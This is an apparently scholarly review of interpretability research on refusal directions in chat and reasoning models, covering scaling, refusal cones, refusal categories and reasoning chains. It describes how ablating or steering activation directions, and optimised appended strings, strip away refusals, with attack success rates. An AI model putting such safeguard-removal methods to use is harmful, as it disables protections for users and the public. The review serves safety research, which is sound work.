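Refusal directions exist at the smallest sizes tested, but directions for some other behaviours don't. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how models give in to user pressure. They asked eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models factual questions, objected to the answers, and recorded whether a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. For questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average activation when it held firm from the average when it gave in.

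They tested each direction on questions they had not used to find it, and counted it as usable only if its AUC reached 0.70 and beat a threshold calculated from shuffled labels.

| Family | Size | AUC | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.678 | No |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 0.632 | No |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.617 | No |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.778 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 0.720 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 0.569 | No |
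| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 0.655 | No |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 0.710 | Yes |

Ablating even a usable direction had a limited effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the rate of giving in by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%, and in Llama-3.1 8B it had no detectable effect. By comparison, ablating the refusal direction removes most refusals in many models.

Part of this contrast may come from how researchers extract the two directions. Aamir and Bin Adil compared different outcomes for the same question, whereas researchers usually extract the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, which also differ in topic. Their positive control, a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one, is closer to the refusal comparison because the text differs. It reached an AUC of 1.000 in all eight models. For a fairer comparison, researchers could extract a refusal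 direction from requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. That direction might well be harder to find in small models.

Aamir and Bin Adil also describe measurement problems that affect comparisons across sizes:

- Changing the numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits altered about one outcome label in ten. Researchers often run large models at lower precision to save memory, so a difference of a few points between a small and a large model could come from the arithmetic. The gap between 0.09 and 0.08 in the Llama-2 curve is well within this range.
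- Software that intervenes on activations made Llama-3.1 8B fall into repetition in 13% of answers, compared with under 1% in the software used for ordinary runs. An ablated model needs a baseline from the same software.
- Searching more positions produces a higher maximum by chance. Ali and colleagues took the best of 32 layers in the 7B model and the best of 80 in the 70B model, which favours the larger one. This bias can't explain the decline they found, and it might have hidden part of it.
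- A well-behaved model provides fewer examples. Qwen2.5 14B gave in least often, so its lower AUC may reflect less data and not a weaker direction. Large models that almost never answer harmful requests would pose the same problem.
- Meta made Llama-3.2 1B and 3B by shrinking Llama-3.1 8B and training them partly on the outputs of larger models. Their results don't count as independent evidence about size.

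Scoring is also a weak point. Aamir and Bin Adil checked their automated judge against human labels only on the two smallest models they had at the time, and Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between judges only on answers from Qwen3.5 4B. If a judge scores a larger model's more careful wording differently, that error would look like an effect of size. None of these problems could raise compliance from a few percent to 80%, so they cast little doubt on the ablation results. They matter far more for the steering results, where models of different sizes often differ by only a few points.

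### Above 100 billion parameters

Searches for research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no measurement of a refusal direction in an open model above 100 billion parameters. The searches covered gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek's models but were not exhaustive, so such a measurement may exist. Running models this large takes a lot of memory, but the method would not have to change.

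The nearest result is from *Refusal Steering* (2025), which tested Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model, on sensitive topics. Projections onto its steering vector correlated most strongly with refusal at layer 42 (0.835). *Refusal Steering* infers from the many sizeable entries in this vector that refusal is not concentrated in a single direction. That doesn't follow, because a single direction can have many non-zero entries, just as (0.6, 0.8) has two. The result extends the range slightly beyond Qwen 72B in total parameters but not in computation per token, because the model uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token.

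## One refusal direction or several, and whether the number depends on size

"A single direction controls refusal" can mean that changing one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, that no other direction would have this effect, or that all refusals share one internal representation. Arditi and colleagues' interventions support only the first claim, and only for harmful requests given alone. They kept one vector per model, did not look for others, and did not compare different kinds of refusal.

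### Finding directions by optimisation

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions without averaging activations. They started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it in small steps that reduced an error score. The score fell when the model answered harmful requests with the vector ablated, refused harmless requests with it added, and kept its answers to harmless requests unchanged with it ablated.

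The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, in percent. A version of StrongREJECT graded the answers.

| Model | No intervention | Difference-in-means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
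| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

The optimised directions were about as effective as the averaged ones, and the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. However, the search still depended partly on the averaged directions, because Wollschläger and colleagues used them to generate the target answers and refusals for the optimisation.

Ablating one direction was at least as effective in larger Qwen2.5 models as in smaller ones. The StrongREJECT score rose from 53% to 76% with size, though this may partly reflect better answers, since StrongREJECT also grades quality. As a side effect, ablating the averaged direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.6 points at 1.5B and 7.5 points at 14B, whereas in the 2024 experiments larger models lost less.

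### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole sets of directions that control refusal. A refusal cone of dimension N starts from N vectors of length 1, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another. It contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) define a cone that contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Negative multiples are excluded because they would work against refusal. Each direction in a refusal cone should control refusal when researchers ablate or add it alone.

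The researchers optimised the N vectors and random mixtures of them together, then ablated 256 directions sampled from each cone. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model. The evidence for five dimensions is weaker in Gemma-2 2B, where the least effective directions became much worse at that size. When the researchers sampled several directions and kept the best one for each prompt, its success rate also stopped improving beyond four dimensions.

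### Cone dimension and model size

Wollschläger and colleagues compared cones in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At every size, the weakest sampled directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, but they did so faster in the smaller models. The researchers conclude that larger models appear to support higher-dimensional cones. They set no minimum success rate for a cone to count, so their results do not give a single cone dimension for each model size.

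They suggest that wider activations leave room for more distinct refusal directions, since an activation has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model. Lack of room alone is unlikely to be the limit, because even the smaller model's activations have room for 1,536 directions at right angles. But greater width also gives the optimisation more numbers to adjust. A five-dimensional cone has 7,680 in the smaller model and 25,600 in the larger one, with the same number of training prompts for both. The optimisation might therefore find more working directions in a wider model even if that model's refusal mechanism were no more complex.

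Wider activations alone could explain the trend, but the models also differ in depth and training. The 1.5B model's success rate was already lower with one direction, so a low score in a larger cone is not entirely due to the added dimensions. Comparing models of different widths but similar depth and training would better test whether width explains the trend.

Cone dimension also differs from the number of directions that researchers must ablate together. Any direction in a five-dimensional cone should work alone. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, one direction was enough in smaller Qwen3 models, but Qwen3 8B needed at least three ablated together to exceed a 50% success rate. Ablating one direction gave success rates above 60% in Qwen2.5 14B, Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B, so the Qwen3 result does not establish a general threshold at 8 billion parameters.

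Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, one direction controlled refusal of harmful requests about as well as two, three or five. Different ways of extracting the direction gave similar control. In the Qwen model, ablating three or more directions made answers less coherent, which could have hidden some benefit of using more.

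Training may affect the number of directions as much as size does. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, linked how easily refusal can be ablated in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to the repetitive openings of its refusals. Training on more varied openings could spread the changes in activations over more directions and make refusal harder to ablate. If developers train larger models on more varied refusals, a difference in training could look like an effect of size.

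### How perpendicular directions can interact

Two refusal directions at right angles may still belong to the same mechanism. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), with one refusal direction along each axis, and the next layer adds half of the first component to the second. Without ablation, the second component rises from 3 to 5. Ablating the first direction gives (0, 3), so the next layer adds nothing and the second component stays at 3. Removing the first direction has therefore weakened the second.

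Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

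The researchers penalised such changes during optimisation and found several nearly independent directions that suppressed refusal more than random ones did, though each additional direction was less effective. In Gemma-2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, but it took four to outperform the difference-in-means direction. These results contradict the claim that only one direction can control refusal, but they also suggest that the difference-in-means direction captures much of the independent directions' separate effects.

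It is less clear whether the model normally uses these extra directions. To test whether input text could affect one of them, the researchers optimised strings that suppressed it when appended to harmful prompts. With these strings, the model complied 36% of the time. So text can affect the direction, but ordinary prompts, which aren't optimised to do so, may not.

### Eleven categories of refusal

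Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Four sets are unrelated to safety: requests that treat the model as a person, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and tasks the model cannot perform. The other seven concern safety, content policy and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

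The researchers extracted a difference-in-means direction for each set. The table gives their results for Gemma-2 9B. The steering columns show how many of 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 harmless ones the model refused when the researchers added that row's direction at a strength of 30. For the last column, they ablated one safety direction and tested the model on prompts from that row's category, all of which it had refused before the ablation.

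| Category | Cosine with general safety direction | Refusal when steered | Over-refusal when steered | Refusal left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 97% | 59% | 11% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| Crime | 0.73 | 98% | 66% | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 99% | 60% | 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 98% | 82% | 6% |
| Safety, second source | 0.66 | 99% | 56% | 15% |
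| Over-refusal test set | 0.63 | 95% | 65% | 4% |
| Model treated as a person | 0.23 | 95% | 38% | 45% |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 92% | 38% | 34% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 96% | 40% | 45% |
| Unsupported task | 0.30 | 91% | 38% | 45% |

The geometric differences reflect more than sampling noise, since directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Some of the differences may still come from the choice of data. The second safety direction has a higher cosine similarity with the direction for questions with no determinate answer (0.72), which came from the same collection, than with the general safety direction (0.66).

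At the same strength, the four non-safety directions caused less over-refusal. At double the strength, 60, they produced 94–100% refusal and 47–71% over-refusal, much like the safety directions at 30. The directions therefore differ in potency but give roughly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's main comparison for Gemma uses a strength of 100, where the model refuses nearly everything and any difference between directions would be hard to detect.

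The directions also changed how Gemma refused. Along the direction for being treated as a person, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in all its refusals. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its refusals. Llama's refusal styles were less distinct.

Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated most safety refusals in Gemma but left 34–45% of the non-safety ones. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore disappeared too, so the categories share part of their mechanism but not all. Llama and Qwen still refused 11–49% of the non-safety prompts, but these figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour.

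The result also depends heavily on which safety direction the researchers ablate. In a separate test on prompts pooled from all categories, ablating the general safety direction removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Ablating a single-category direction removed at most 14.1%, even though adding one could cause refusal. But ablating a direction from another selection of 32 harmful prompts, taken from the same source as the general safety set, removed 75.8%.

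A direction derived from a mix of prompts from all 11 categories might capture what the categories share. In Qwen 7B, three ways of mixing them removed an average of 27.0% to 51.4% of refusals. The paper's main text lists 87.1% for a mixed direction, but the appendix gives that figure for a curated set from a single source. The best mixing method averaged 78.9% in Gemma and 65.5% in Llama, so the evidence for a shared component is stronger in those models.

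### Shared and category-specific features

To explain why different directions had similar effects, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of thousands, each with its own direction. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones.

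Adding the average direction of the top ten features increased both refusal and over-refusal, as the original directions had. Random features had a much weaker effect. Weighted sums of the top-ranked features closely matched the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. The researchers propose that all the categories share a core of refusal features, while less common features determine the style or subject. The more specific features include one for harassment and another for requests to transcribe audio that the model cannot access.

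The size of the core is uncertain. For layer 20 of Gemma, the paper reports that about 893 of the top 1,000 features appear in all 11 lists. But two of the lists share only 767 features, so the core cannot be larger than that. Even 767 may be too high, because only about 91 features are active in a typical activation at this layer. Many of the 1,000 may therefore hardly differ between refused and answered prompts.

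*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) provides causal evidence that the same model has different refusal features for different categories of request. Ablating 250 features associated with harmful content reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused 100% of questions about its instructions. Ablating 250 features associated with those questions reduced their refusal rate to 35%, while the rate for harmful requests was still 95%. However, the model often gave an evasive answer instead of a formal refusal and disclosed little more. Each test used at most 20 prompts per category.

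When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction to questions about the model's instructions, the model still usually refused, but its use of words about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same length, the rate was 2.16 or lower. The direction can therefore affect the stated reason for a refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

### What a single direction can leave out

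Arditi and colleagues could reply that a direction can control a behaviour without capturing every feature that contributes to it. Suppose the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) combines two features, one along each axis. If most harmful prompts activate both in about this proportion, ablating r removes most of the signal. A prompt that activates only the first feature, at (5, 0), has a component of 3 along r, and ablation leaves it at (3.2, −2.4). More than half of the first feature remains and could still cause a refusal.

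This reply holds for most refusals of harmful requests in the models tested, but it does not support the claim that all refusals share one representation. When Wang, Miehling and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request, ablating the safety direction had little effect on those refusals. Directions designed for this kind of refusal did not reliably remove it either, even when the researchers used five. They extracted those directions after the model had written a complete answer, so the directions may represent the text of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse. That problem does not affect the result for the safety direction.

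Over-refusal may also be harder to summarise with one direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), explaining 80% of the variation took more principal components for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This does not necessarily mean that more directions control over-refusal, since some of the variation could reflect the topics of the prompts.

### Comparing directions between languages and sizes

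Two directions in a refusal cone can both control refusal even when their cosine similarity is 0, so a low cosine similarity between directions from two languages does not by itself indicate separate mechanisms. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that geometrically different vectors produced equivalent behaviour for five other traits in two models.

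The Bashkir direction that Ivanova extracted from Qwen2.5 14B was almost at a right angle to the English one, but the two could still interact. Researchers could ablate the English direction during Bashkir prompts and measure whether activation along the Bashkir direction weakens in later layers, then do the reverse. If ablating each direction suppressed refusal in its own language without affecting the other direction, that would be much better evidence of separate mechanisms than the angle between them.

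Moderately similar directions don't necessarily work, either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for a behaviour other than refusal in Qwen3.5 9B had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 but had no effect when added.

Comparing model sizes is harder because researchers cannot calculate a cosine similarity between activations of different widths. They can only compare relationships within each model, such as the similarity of its English and Thai directions. Random directions also tend to have cosine similarities closer to zero in wider models. In d dimensions, the standard deviation of these similarities is 1/√d, which is about 0.026 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.014 in the 14B model. A similarity of 0.05 is therefore about two standard deviations above zero in the smaller model and three and a half in the larger one.

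Khindkar and Povarova compared the refusal directions for harmful content and for questions about the model's instructions in two sizes of Gemma-2. The cosine similarity was 0.28 in the 2B model and 0.25 in the 9B model. Both values are far above chance, and they don't suggest that the two kinds of refusal become more separate as the model grows.

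## Four reasoning models: where refusal is decided and what ablation achieves

A reasoning model could decide to refuse before its chain of thought, during it, or only when it moves on to the answer. This makes reasoning models a hard test for the refusal direction, because ablation has more to overcome than in a chat model. If the model writes in its chain that a request is dangerous, those words stay in its context even when ablation has removed the direction from every activation. The model might then refuse because of the text, even without the direction. The ablated model also has to keep reasoning coherently for thousands of tokens.

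Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. The first version, posted in July 2025 as *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, dealt mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In it, they concluded that the model decides whether to refuse within the chain of thought, not at the end of the prompt. They also reported that a "caution" direction, taken from the first 150 tokens of the chain, controls this decision. Ablating the direction raised the average StrongREJECT score on refused prompts from 0.00 to 0.71.

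The first version listed weaknesses including a single main model, one sample per prompt and no benchmark tests of general ability. The current version addresses all three and claims less. It concludes that refusal is not decided solely before the chain of thought begins, and that ablation works less reliably in these models than in chat models.

### How the four models learned to reason

Three of the four models are distilled. DeepSeek made two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by training Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on about 800,000 outputs of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 partly for safety, using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It documents no such training for the two smaller models, which may have learned to refuse by imitating R1. The third, Qwen3-8B, learned to reason from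 a larger Qwen3 model, without reinforcement learning.

Of the four models, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has documented safety training of its reasoning. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which first teaches a model to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought and reason about them. In a second stage, the model is trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from a safety-aware judge model.

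Of 487 test prompts, GPT-OSS-20B refused 93.4%, Qwen3-8B 60.0%, the distilled Llama model 38.7% and the distilled Qwen model 29.8%. The prompts include borderline requests as well as clearly harmful ones, so some of the refusals may be unnecessary. The ranking fits the differences in training, but GPT-OSS-20B is the only safety-trained model and also differs from the others in developer, size and architecture, so it's unclear which of these differences matters.

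### Five chains of thought and five answers to each

If the prompt alone determines whether a model refuses, it shouldn't matter which chain of thought the model writes. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 prompts from five safety test sets and had each model write five chains per prompt and five answers per chain, sampling at random so that the chains and answers could differ. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT and calculated the standard deviation of the scores both over all 25 answers to a prompt and within each set of five that followed the same chain.

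In the paper's two-chain example, every answer after the first chain scores 0 and every answer after the second scores 1. The overall spread is 0.5, but the spread within each chain is 0. The table adds two other cases, with four answers per chain.

| Case | Scores after chain 1 | Scores after chain 2 | Overall spread | Average spread within chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain determines the outcome | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
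| The chain makes no difference | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model always refuses | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last case is ambiguous. The model may have decided before writing anything, or it may reach the same conclusion in every chain.

When the researchers held the chain of thought fixed, the average spread fell in all four models. It fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in the distilled Llama model and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's spread starts low because the model refuses nearly everything, but its answer is almost completely predictable once it has written a chain.

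Some of this fall would occur by chance. If a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once, for no reason connected with the chain, the overall spread is 0.20. The chain with the one compliance has a spread of 0.4 and the other four have none, so the average within chains is 0.08, which is 59% lower. When compliance and refusal are equally likely, the expected fall by chance is only about 12%. The halving in the distilled Llama model therefore probably overstates the effect of the chain. The 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be due to chance alone.

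Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. For the next experiment, the researchers selected prompts with an overall spread of at least 0.43 and an average spread within chains of at most 0.03. If every score is 0 or 1, a prompt can meet both conditions only when two or three of its five chains always lead to compliance and the others always lead to refusal. If 10 compliant answers were placed at random among the 25, they would fill exactly two chains about once in 327,000 attempts. Both the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B had at least 32 such prompts. Since each prompt was the same across its five chains, the differences in outcome must come from the text of the chains.

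The variance test measures how much the chain matters but not what in it matters, so it doesn't show that the models weigh up the request there. A chance choice of words could commit a model to one outcome, with the rest of the chain merely following from it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) questions the general belief that reasoning makes models safer by giving them room to check a planned answer, and the variance test is compatible with that doubt.

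### Following the outcome sentence by sentence

To find where in the chain the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues drew 32 of these prompts for each of two models, the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, the model wrote the rest of the chain and an answer ten times. The spread of the ten outcomes is 0.5 if five comply fully and five refuse, 0.3 if nine refuse, and 0 if all ten refuse.

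In the distilled Llama model, the spread dropped sharply near the start of the chain, in many cases after the first sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually. The results for individual chains also changed gradually, which suggests that the smooth average curve was not produced by chains that each switched abruptly at a different point.

Chain length could still explain part of the contrast, because the researchers measured position as a fraction of the whole chain. The first sentence is a quarter of a four-sentence chain but a fortieth of a 40-sentence chain. A model with short chains could therefore settle the outcome in its first sentence and still appear slower. In the paper's printed examples, GPT-OSS-20B writes a few sentences before refusing, while the DeepSeek models write several paragraphs. Counting sentences from the start would remove this problem.

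The 32 prompts are also atypical, because the researchers chose ones where different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes. GPT-OSS-20B in particular refuses most prompts whatever the chain, and the experiment doesn't show when it decides in those cases. The experiment also finds only the point where the text of the chain commits the model to an outcome, and probes of the activations might detect a refusal signal earlier.

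To examine the early commitment in the distilled Llama model more closely, the researchers took opening sentences from its own chains of thought and had the model continue 15 times from each. For one prompt, five openings with very similar meanings produced average scores between 0.00 and 0.98. Two led to compliance nearly every time, and the other three mostly led to refusal.

The same five openings ranked in the same order in the distilled Qwen model, except that two tied at 1.00. One opening, however, averaged 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the pattern from DeepSeek-R1, their shared teacher. This is plausible, but the test included no model with a different teacher. If Qwen3-8B, which had one, reacted to the openings in the same way, the pattern would more likely come from ordinary language use than from DeepSeek-R1.

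The distilled Llama model commits early, somewhat like a chat model, whose first words largely settle whether it refuses. The distilled model's first words are part of its chain of thought, but training it to imitate a teacher's reasoning has apparently not made it reason about refusal over many sentences. GPT-OSS-20B's training rewards reasoning about safety rules, which could explain why it commits more gradually.

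### Directions from the prompt and from the chain

For the ablation experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues extracted two refusal directions from each model. Each was the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it consistently refused and on prompts it consistently answered. One direction used the tokens at the end of the prompt, and the other used all the tokens in the chain of thought. They ablated each direction and tested the altered models on 24 prompts that all four unaltered models refused, with up to 25 answers per prompt. They also ran the full set of 487 test prompts.

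The table gives the average StrongREJECT score on the 24 prompts and the percentage of the full set that each model refused. An unfinished answer gets a StrongREJECT score of 0.

| Model | Score, chain direction | Score, prompt direction | Refused, unaltered | Refused, chain direction | Refused, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
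| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

Ablation greatly reduced refusal in every model, including the one with safety training. The full-set percentages overstate the reduction, because they seem to count a prompt as refused only if its average score is below 0.4. If a model fully answered a prompt half the time and refused it half the time, the prompt would average 0.5 and wouldn't count as refused.

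In Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the scores on the 24 prompts have standard deviations between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. Most scores must therefore be near 0 or 1. After ablation, these models complied fully on some attempts but still refused or failed to finish on others.

With only 24 prompts, the margin of error for an average can be as large as 0.2, and only the distilled Llama model shows a clear difference between the two directions. In most of these models, then, a usable direction can be found as early as the closing tokens of the prompt. This doesn't show that refusal is decided there, because the researchers removed the direction throughout generation, and a direction found at the end of the prompt could affect refusal during the chain of thought.

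A model's sensitivity to its opening sentence doesn't predict which direction will work. The Llama result seems to fit the sentence-by-sentence experiment, since refusal is decided early in the chain and the direction from the chain works far better. But the distilled Qwen model reacts to opening sentences in much the same way, and the direction from the prompt did at least as well on that model.

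The direction from the chain is also ambiguous, because many tokens in a chain that ends in refusal belong to sentences about danger, law or policy, and averaging over them may capture cautious wording as well as a decision to refuse. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity in all four models. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal, but different kinds of text at the two positions could also lower the similarity.

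The first version of the study reported that intervening only while the distilled Llama model wrote its chain of thought was enough to control the final answer. This intervention changes both the text of the chain and the activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) separates the two by steering a model while holding its reasoning fixed.

### Is ablation really weaker than in chat models?

Yamaguchi and colleagues compare their results with those Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, but they did not test chat models on the same prompts with the same judge, so the difference could come partly from the test. Their 24 prompts are unusually difficult, since all four models refused them. In the experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues, chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters had StrongREJECT scores of about 70 to 80% after ablation. Using the better direction for each model, both DeepSeek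 models scored higher than that, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B scored lower.

Chat models also vary in how much ablation reduces refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a direction at one layer cut refusal from 57.5% to 0% in an OLMo model and from 100% to 0% in a Qwen model, but only from 90.0% to 47.5% in a Llama model. This edit is weaker than ablation at every layer, so the Llama result may understate the effect of full ablation. Still, a reasoning model that keeps refusing half the time is within the range seen in chat models.

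In the reasoning study, the researchers selected the layer for each direction on a small part of the test set, which could make ablation look slightly stronger than it would on new prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models tested, was also the StrongREJECT judge, so it graded its own answers as well as the others'. The effect of this on its scores is unknown.

### Lost ability and unfinished answers

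In most of the chat models tested in 2024, ablation barely changed general ability. Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses when they ablated the direction from the chain of thought and ran the benchmarks AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning tasks). The ablated models did worse in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms, so a score of 50% would fall to between 47.5% and 35%.

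They interpret the losses as evidence that refusal is less separable from general ability in reasoning models. Another possible explanation is the choice of benchmarks. Most of the 2024 tests needed little written reasoning, and the largest loss there (13% relative, in Qwen 7B) was also in mathematics. Small disturbances are more likely to cause an error in a long chain of reasoning. If ablation added a 0.01% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, about 1% of 100-token answers would fail, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers.

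Some individual losses may also be noise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so for a model that solves nine of them, one more error is a relative loss of 11%. Running the same benchmarks with random directions ablated would show how much of the damage any ablation would cause.

Ablating the direction from the prompt appears to damage GPT-OSS-20B. On the 24 prompts, the unaltered models failed to finish their chains of thought within their fixed token limits between 0.3% and 2.4% of the time. Ablating the direction from the chain raised this to between 2.4% and 4.1%. Ablating it from the prompt had little effect on the rate in the three distilled models, but raised it from 2.4% to 39.9% in GPT-OSS-20B, where some chains repeated endlessly or turned into gibberish.

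GPT-OSS-20B's score of 0.562 with the direction from the prompt counts unfinished answers as 0, so the 60% that the model finished must have averaged about 0.94. This direction removed nearly all refusal from the finished answers, but it also left the model unable to complete many others. The direction from the chain did less damage, since the model finished nearly all its answers, but it also suppressed refusal less thoroughly, with an average of only about 0.54.

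### Refused and answered requests as the contrast

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared prompts that a model refused with prompts that it answered, all from the same collection of safety tests, whereas the 2024 study compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. Many of the answered prompts are on similar topics to the refused ones, and some are harmful, so the subtraction should remove some of the model's representation of harm and leave more of what distinguishes refusal.

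Ablation could be weaker if the direction contains less information about harm, because an ablated model can still recognise a harmful request and say so in its chain of thought, which gives it another chance to refuse. In the paper's examples of successful ablation, several models comply even though they mention illegality or danger in their reasoning, so they had kept some recognition of harm.

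The first version contains a more direct test. When the researchers added harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca to the answered group, bringing the contrast closer to the 2024 one, the average score after ablation in the distilled Llama model rose from 0.71 to 0.78. This also enlarged the dataset, so the change in contrast may not explain all of the gain. The score rose to 0.86 when they also ran the chain of thought through the model without the prompt while recording activations. They still kept the original contrast for their main analysis because they thought the harmless prompts added noise to the signal they wanted to isolate.

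A gain of 0.07 is much smaller than the effect of token choice in the current results. In the distilled Llama model, the same refused-versus-answered contrast gave 0.888 with tokens from the chain and 0.294 with tokens from the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B also fits the explanation poorly. It refuses so often that the few prompts it consistently answers are probably mostly harmless. That would make its contrast the closest of the four to the usual one, yet its scores were among the lowest.

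Experiments using the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests disagree on whether ablating one direction is enough in Qwen3 models. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 91% attack success rate in Qwen3-14B after ablating one such direction, but *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* found that one was not enough for Qwen3 8B. The forum post *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* also argues that refusal has several dimensions in larger models, with much of its new evidence coming from reasoning models. Its examples use the same contrast, so if the post is right, ablating a single direction would leave some refusal in place whichever contrast the researchers used.

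The contrast therefore probably explains a small part of the weaker effect. In Qwen3-8B, a refusal mechanism with several dimensions would explain the effect at least as well. In GPT-OSS-20B, the unfinished answers alone account for most of the shortfall with the direction from the prompt.

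## One reasoning model steered with its reasoning kept, removed or regenerated

If a reasoning model complies after researchers steer it throughout its chain of thought, the cause could be the changed activations, the changed text or both. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues separated these causes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by steering the model away from refusal and controlling which chain of thought, if any, came before the answer.

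They calculated difference-in-means directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. One direction came from the last template token after the instruction, and the other came from the end of the chain of thought. To steer the model, they subtracted a multiple of one direction at a single layer and at all tokens. They tested this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that the model refused without steering. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each request had one answer per condition.

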